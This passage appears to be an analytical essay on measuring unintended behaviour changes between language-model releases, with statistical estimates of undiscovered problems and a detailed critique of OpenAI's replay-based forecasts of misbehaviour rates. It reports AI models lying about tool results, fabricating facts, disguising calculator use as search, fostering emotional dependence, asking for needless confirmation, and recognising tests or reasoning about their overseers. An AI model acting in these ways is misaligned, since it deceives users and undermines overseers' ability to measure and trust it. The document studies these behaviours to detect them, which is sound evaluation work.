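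The text used for the comparison also matters. Comparisons on Spanish and multilingual text turned up words for colors, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish. Diff Mining seems well suited to finding habits tied to particular words, like the goblins. A loss of accuracy would be harder to find this way, because wrong answers don't share particular words.

MNEME's figures need the most care. For the insecure-code test, Kassem and colleagues report an accuracy of 68.2%, a precision of 100% and a recall of 68.2%. These figures are consistent only if every case in the test was harmful, so a program that always answered "harmful" would have scored 100%. The same seems to be true of a test on ordinary instruction tuning, which can weaken a model's safety training. MNEME scored 92.9% on that test, while GPT-4o scored 94.1% by guessing from the topic of the training, without comparing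 the two models. (The paper's introduction gives lower figures for MNEME on these tests, 50% and 85%.) MNEME did much better than GPT-4o's guesses on the weapons test, which is better evidence that comparing the models helps.

### Discoveries in real models

Finding an unknown change in a real model is closer to what a developer needs, but nobody can tell what share of the changes the method found.

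Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of a newer version. Both of their methods indicated that the preview used more tables, a change Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Mathematical notation rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Tables are easy to count once someone knows to look for them, and the comparison was useful because it showed the researchers what to count.

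Pope and colleagues examined three modified models, one of which they made by using an existing procedure to edit ten facts in a Llama 3 model. A standard yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change in this model. But 41 of 135 proposed differences passed when the researchers used written answers to personality prompts, and 37 of 50 passed on prompts about people and social groups. The edited model kept bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edited facts concerned Tirana, Albania's capital. Unexpectedly, it also justified harm or deception more readily.

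Whether a researcher finds side effects can depend on the choice of prompts. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 differences passed on personality prompts, so a researcher who had used only those would have reported no side effects. But about 10 of 50 passed on prompts about people and groups, where the model left blanks, gave vague answers and made more factual mistakes. The effect was mild, and the judge, given one answer from each version, would have told them apart at most 64% of the time.

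Another of the three models, trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, rejected harmful requests more consistently than the original and was more supportive of human oversight. A comparison that starts without a list of expected changes records improvements as readily as losses, so it gives a fairer idea of how often tuning does damage than a catalogue of incidents does.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different companies. They found an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but they already suspected ideological differences because of earlier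 research.

Most of the features that the researchers' crosscoders assigned to a single model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. Results also varied by chance between training runs. When the Qwen and Llama crosscoder was trained three times, the feature for the Chinese Communist Party appeared every time and the one for American exceptionalism appeared twice. The researchers therefore recommend using the method for screening and following it with other tests.

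They suggest that model diffing might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before its release, but they haven't tested this, and their preliminary experiments give a reason to doubt it. Their method struggled when they compared a model with a tuned version of itself, which is the comparison a developer needs to measure degradation.

### Estimating what remains unfound

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many cases both missed. A single search allows a similar estimate, because the number of kinds of problem found only once suggests how many kinds were not found at all.

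In an invented example, an audit of 10,000 responses from the chat assistant finds 40 kinds of problem, with no more than one problem in any response. Twelve kinds appear in one response each, six appear in two each, and the other 22 appear more often.

The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next response shows a new kind of problem is

(kinds seen once) / (responses) = 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%.

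This is because a response picked at random from the audit has a 12 in 10,000 chance of containing the only example of some problem, which would be new to anyone who had read just the other 9,999. The next response after the audit has almost the same chance, about 0.12%, of showing a new kind of problem. If an assistant gives a million answers a day, about 1,200 of them would show kinds of problems missing from the audit.

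*Chao's estimate* gives a lower bound on the number of kinds:

40 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 52.

*Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* gives the full formula, which multiplies the added term by (n − 1)/n for n observations, though this makes no practical difference here. The paper also explains that the formula uses only rare kinds because any audit will find the common ones, so they contain almost no information about what the audit missed. The estimate is about right on average if the rare kinds are all equally frequent, and tends to be too low otherwise.

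The estimate of 52 kinds of problem can be far too low. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 further problems, each affecting one response in a million. An audit of 10,000 responses would catch about ten of them, nearly always once each, so they could account for most of the 12 problems seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of meeting a new problem would still be roughly right, but there would be more than 1,000 kinds of problem instead of 52. The estimated chance is therefore more dependable than the estimated number of kinds, and usually more useful.

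Even that chance is uncertain when it rests on 12 cases. The usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.22%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds for any pattern of problems. For 10,000 responses the bound is 5.1 percentage points, so it guarantees only that the chance is below about 5.2%.

Both estimates also depend on how the auditor sorts problems into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the Good-Turing method to machine learning and describes the choice of what counts as a "species" as a key step. Suppose four of the 12 problems seen once turn out to be common problems described in different words, such as "invents a source" and "cites a paper that doesn't exist". Merging the duplicates leaves 36 kinds, eight of them seen once. The chance of a new kind then falls to 0.08%, and Chao's estimate falls from 52 to about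 41.

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (July 2026), Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the Good-Turing formula to the decision to release software. They show that, on average, the formula slightly overstates the chance of meeting an undiscovered defect, because it gives the chance for someone who has seen one observation fewer than the auditor. Overstating the chance is safer than understating it.

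The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the mean estimate was 29.3% and the mean true value was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the samples. A developer with one audit should therefore add a margin for sampling error before treating the result as an upper bound.

The meaning of the bound depends on its denominator. If the 40 kinds of problem appeared in 500 of the 10,000 responses, then 12/10,000 estimates the share of *responses* with a new kind of problem, while 12/500, or 2.4%, estimates the share of *problems* that are new. The data must also record how often people encounter each defect. Many public bug lists have one entry per defect, so the formula gives 100% for them however good the software is. The bound also doesn't account for severity, so a dangerous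 dose and a misplaced comma count equally.

Developers usually calculate such a figure more than once. If they recalculate it after every batch and stop when it looks low enough, they will sometimes stop when it is low only by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that remains valid however often developers check it.

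The method works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value u. Each response multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(u − Z),

where λ is the size of the bet, and Z is 1 if the response shows a new kind of failure and 0 if it doesn't. As long as the true chance is u or higher, the bets don't favor the gambler, who has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. A developer who sees the money reach $20 can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is now below u. With u = 0.2% and λ = 1, this takes about 1,500 responses in a row without a new kind of failure, which agrees with the 3/n rule. A single new failure early on would almost wipe out a bet of that size, so Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting points.

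A test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. The chance of finding a new kind of failure began at about 15%, and the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%. Certifying a chance as low as 0.12% would take far more sessions.

### From a difference to a degradation

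All these estimates cover only problems the detector could recognize. If the grader in the invented audit can't tell a wrong dose from a right one, wrong doses never enter the count of kinds seen once. The estimate would still be 0.12% even if half the assistant's answers about doses were wrong. Kempf and colleagues likewise say their framework can't assess whether true differences go undetected.

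The developer can reveal some of these blind spots by planting changes on purpose. For example, it could train a copy of the assistant to get one dose in 20 wrong and see whether the comparison detects the errors. But this helps only with problems that somebody can imagine well enough to plant.

Whether a difference is a degradation depends on what people value. The Gemini preview's tables may help someone comparing phones but annoy someone who listens to answers through a screen reader. The judges should therefore include users with different needs, and they shouldn't know which version is newer. If they disagree, the developer should report which users the change is worse for.

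Counting differences requires judgment too. Pope and colleagues' comparison with the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs produced 108 passing descriptions from one set of prompts, but many overlapped. If ten descriptions of the same harmful habit count separately but a broad improvement in honesty counts once, tuning will look much more damaging than it was. The developer should merge overlapping descriptions before anyone judges which changes are for the worse, so that those judgments can't influence the merging.

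## A worked case: forecasting misbehavior rates before a model release

OpenAI has combined a fixed list of behaviors with an open search for new ones, and checked the results against real use. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reported forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways in ChatGPT, along with the rates they later observed. Their method has five steps:

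1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that aren't on the list yet.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to the list and freeze a grading prompt for each behavior. The share of new answers that a grader flags is the forecast for that behavior.
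5. After the release, the same graders score the new model's real answers.

For example, a user might have chatted with GPT-5.2 about a holiday and then asked whether two drugs are safe together. The replay keeps the conversation through that question and has GPT-5.4 answer it. The sample consists of real conversations, so nobody has to guess which situations will cause trouble. The replay stops after one answer, so it can't show how the user would have reacted to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

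The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 behaviors involve harmful content, such as hate or help with crimes. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done. The grader (GPT-5) also reads the model's private reasoning when judging those nine.

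The rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use, because the sample leaves out business customers, software developers, OpenAI's employees, conversations with attached files, and anyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also leaves out Temporary Chats, which people may prefer for their most sensitive questions.

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses. They predicted that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, and more accurate than estimates based on OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's answers.

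### Good and bad forecasts

These six of the 20 behaviors include some of the best and worst forecasts. The rates are per 100,000 answers.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
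| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive. Lying about tools, such as inventing results that a tool never returned, became three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. A developer who had such a forecast would have a reason to fix the problem before release.

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The replay indicated that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast for emotional reliance, which means encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, was also wrong about the direction of change. Emotional reliance is among the listed behaviors closest to what went wrong with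 GPT-4o.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. A perfect replay would reproduce the real rates apart from chance, so any larger gap must come from the replay itself. The remaining error comes from using GPT-5.2's conversations, because people may ask a new model different things. Faults in the replay caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating answers with different software from the live product, which they say they have since corrected.

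OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter summary of the work, gives a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases studied. But reusing GPT-5.2's rates as forecasts for GPT-5.4 gives about the same median error, and a worst error of about fivefold instead of 21-fold.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs from three releases. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviors are always far more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the observed rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

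The forecasts did better at predicting the direction of large changes. Nine of the harmful-content categories have results from the hard prompts, which gives 27 changes over three releases. Thirteen of these were at least 1.5-fold. The replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts did so for seven.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses involve extremism. Those prompts never drew an extremist answer from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the replay gets nine out of ten right and the hard prompts get seven. Only four of the 13 changes come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts; the other nine come from earlier releases, for which the researchers made their "forecasts" in retrospect. The replay got all four GPT-5.4 changes right and the hard prompts got two, an encouraging result but from very few cases.

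### Why the first hypothesis failed

Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. They were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse.

The score measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast p and an observed rate r, it is

−[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)],

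and lower is better. This gives common behaviors much more weight than rare ones. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and it lost to the old rate by about 0.001. For extremism, the forecast beat the old rate, but by only 0.000014, about a seventieth as much. Without fabricated facts, the forecasts would have won on average. But without lying about tools, they would have lost by far more, so two common behaviors largely decide the result.

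Williams and colleagues point out that the forecasts were more accurate than the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, compared with three of the other nine. They consider large changes the most important to predict, which seems right. But this grouping puts the old rates at a disadvantage, because the first group contains only categories where the old rate was off by at least 1.5-fold. A developer has to decide whether to trust a forecast before knowing which group a behavior will fall into.

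OpenAI's summary presents only the large-change comparison. Someone who read just that page would not learn that the forecasts failed to beat the old rates overall.

### Revisions and corrections

The researchers registered their first forecasts around the time of GPT-5.4's release in March 2026. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, more than six weeks after the release. They say nobody on the team looked at the results used for validation until April 21.

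After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had made the new method look better by comparison. One had made the estimates from hard prompts less accurate. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

| Version | Wins against old rates | p-value | Wins against hard prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
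| March forecasts | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The first hypothesis had no support at any stage. The second passed the usual 5% threshold in the end, but Williams and colleagues say this result isn't confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

The result also passed only narrowly. The test averages the nine score differences under each of the 512 possible combinations of signs. The average was at least as favorable as the observed one in 24 combinations, and the result would have failed the test if there had been 26.

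The April forecasts are fair evidence of how well the improved replay predicts real use, since the outcomes were still unseen. But they couldn't have influenced the decision to release GPT-5.4. The forecasts in the first row are better evidence of what OpenAI could have learned from the method at the time, and they did not clearly beat either alternative.

### Fourteen rises and thirteen falls

The study is also useful because it reports observed rates for the same behaviors in four successive models, whether those rates rose or fell. These are the rates per 100,000 answers for the nine categories that OpenAI also tests with hard prompts.

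| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
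| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Misbehavior rates in the nine categories rose 14 times and fell 13 times from one model to the next. An incident catalogue would probably have included some of the rises and none of the falls. Violence rose every time, while self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing fell every time. The other six categories each changed direction at least once. Hate, for example, more than tripled, then halved, then doubled.

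Counting how many categories rose and how many fell gives tiny changes the same weight as large ones. Self-harm fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000, but a sample of 200,000 conversations contains only about 11 cases at that rate, so the fall is meaningless. The sum of the rates rises from 195 to 274 per 100,000, mainly because of sexual content, harassment and hate. That total ignores severity and counts an answer twice if it belongs to two categories, but it shows that the overall rate can change even when rises and falls are evenly split.

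Rates also changed while a single model was in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that the median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, though the reverse was true for the categories that varied most. A typical difference between two releases could therefore be ordinary variation, but the largest differences are harder to explain that way. OpenAI sometimes changed a model's standing instructions during a deployment, so conditions weren't always constant even for one model. The researchers concluded that they should probably have replayed only the most recent conversations instead of sampling a longer period.

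These figures can't show how often optimization harms unmeasured qualities, because OpenAI was already tracking all nine. It reports on them in its *system cards*, the safety documents that accompany its releases, and can hold back a model that does badly. Untracked qualities don't have that safeguard, so they might get worse more often. But they might also get worse less often, if the nine include the qualities most likely to go wrong. The table also can't reliably show how the harm changes as optimization increases, because successive releases aren't steps in optimization strength.

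### How common a new problem could be without being noticed

Calculator hacking was itself once an untracked behavior. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. This was a fairly easy test because the behavior was common in GPT-5.1 and the researchers already knew what they hoped to find.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misalignment, as the third hypothesis had predicted. The strength of this evidence depends on how common a behavior could be without being detected. The researchers assumed the audit would detect any new behavior that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 answers. They allowed a 5% overall chance of missing any new kind of misalignment and assumed there were at most ten such kinds, so they allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each one.

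If a behavior has a rate of θ, the expected number of cases is λ = 700,000 × θ. The chance of getting fewer than ten is approximately

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!).

| Expected cases | Rate | Chance of fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0014% | 46% |
| 15 | 0.0021% | 7% |
| 20 | 0.0029% | 0.5% |

The threshold is therefore 20 expected cases, a rate of 0.0029%, or about one answer in 35,000. A behavior just below it could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion answers.

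The threshold depends little on the assumed number of new kinds of misbehavior. Allowing for 100 of them would raise the requirement only from 20 expected cases to about 24. The assumption that the audit detects every case in its sample matters much more. If it detected only one in ten, the threshold would rise tenfold to 0.029%, just below the 0.035% rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

The threshold is also higher before release if the replay uses fewer conversations. With 200,000 replayed answers, the same calculation gives 0.01%, or one answer in 10,000. OpenAI's summary gives one message in 200,000 as the lower limit for behaviors the method can measure. At that rate, even 700,000 answers would contain only three or four cases. Detecting rarer failures requires other methods, such as deliberately difficult tests or extrapolation from the riskiest prompts.

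The audit covered only misalignment, so GPT-5.4's goblins don't contradict its result. A developer who wants to find unexpected changes of any kind would need a broader audit.

### Whether the model recognizes the replay

Williams and colleagues checked in three ways whether GPT-5.2 could recognize a replayed conversation as a test. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and searched it for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how people or programs are overseeing the model.

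| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The separate copy mostly reacted to obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it wrongly flagged often involved people informally testing the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

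The replay was much closer to real use than to any conventional test, but all three of its rates were lower than the real ones, two of them by more than a third. One reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests a reason. The simpler replays may contain fewer of the tool errors and other surprises that can make a model suspect a test.

These results may not carry over to newer models. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

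*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did change the results, and correct and false descriptions changed them in opposite directions. Recognizing a test therefore does not always improve a model's behavior, and a model that misunderstands the test can look worse than it is.

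The graders face a related difficulty because several categories depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. For example, an answer counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew the claim was untrue. If a newer model wrote down less of its reasoning, its measured rate could fall even if it misled people just as often. This may become a bigger problem. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening.

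### Replaying agents' work

Replaying a chat is easier than replaying the work of an agent that edits files and sends requests to other systems. The files have usually changed since then, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools.

They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. The simulated tools worked best with access to the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only connections to network services. A judge that compared a simulated ending with the real one picked the wrong one as real 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the replays look real to that judge,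 but weaker evidence that they produce the right rates of misbehavior. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks did, however, give rates close to the real ones.

OpenAI's summary says that, in replays run before its release, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI has since made the method part of its release reporting, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behavior with replays of internal coding tasks. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 such tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as OpenAI's Sol model. Comparing that forecast with flags from real use would show whether the method works as well for agents as for chat.

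### What outsiders can check

People outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older OpenAI models and people who let researchers publish their anonymized chats in return for free access. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

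*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models. The correlation between WildChat forecasts and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but they usually can't detect that a problem has doubled.

The forecast errors for the six behaviors most connected with using tools or completing longer tasks, such as lying about tools and calculator hacking, were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviors. This isn't surprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Even so, the WildChat replays showed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one.

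Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold in Sheahan and Carroll's analysis. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, probably because a grader who can't see the model's doubts can't tell an answer that hides them from a confident one.

Public conversations also let researchers compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, the two rankings almost matched. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high, but Sheahan and Carroll suggest it could also mean that both methods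 mostly measure general quality. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models, although an older OpenAI judge gave nearly the same ranking.

Outsiders have to take other parts of the study on trust. They can compare the registered forecasts with the published rates, but they can't regrade the conversations or confirm that nobody had seen the outcomes before April 21. The date of the first registration is also slightly puzzling. Williams and colleagues say they registered on March 6, before the release, but their measurement period, which was meant to start seven days after the release, started on March 12. A difference in time zones might explain this. The lack of outside access is a larger problem, but an independent auditor could solve it by confidentially rerunning the frozen graders on a sample of the conversations.
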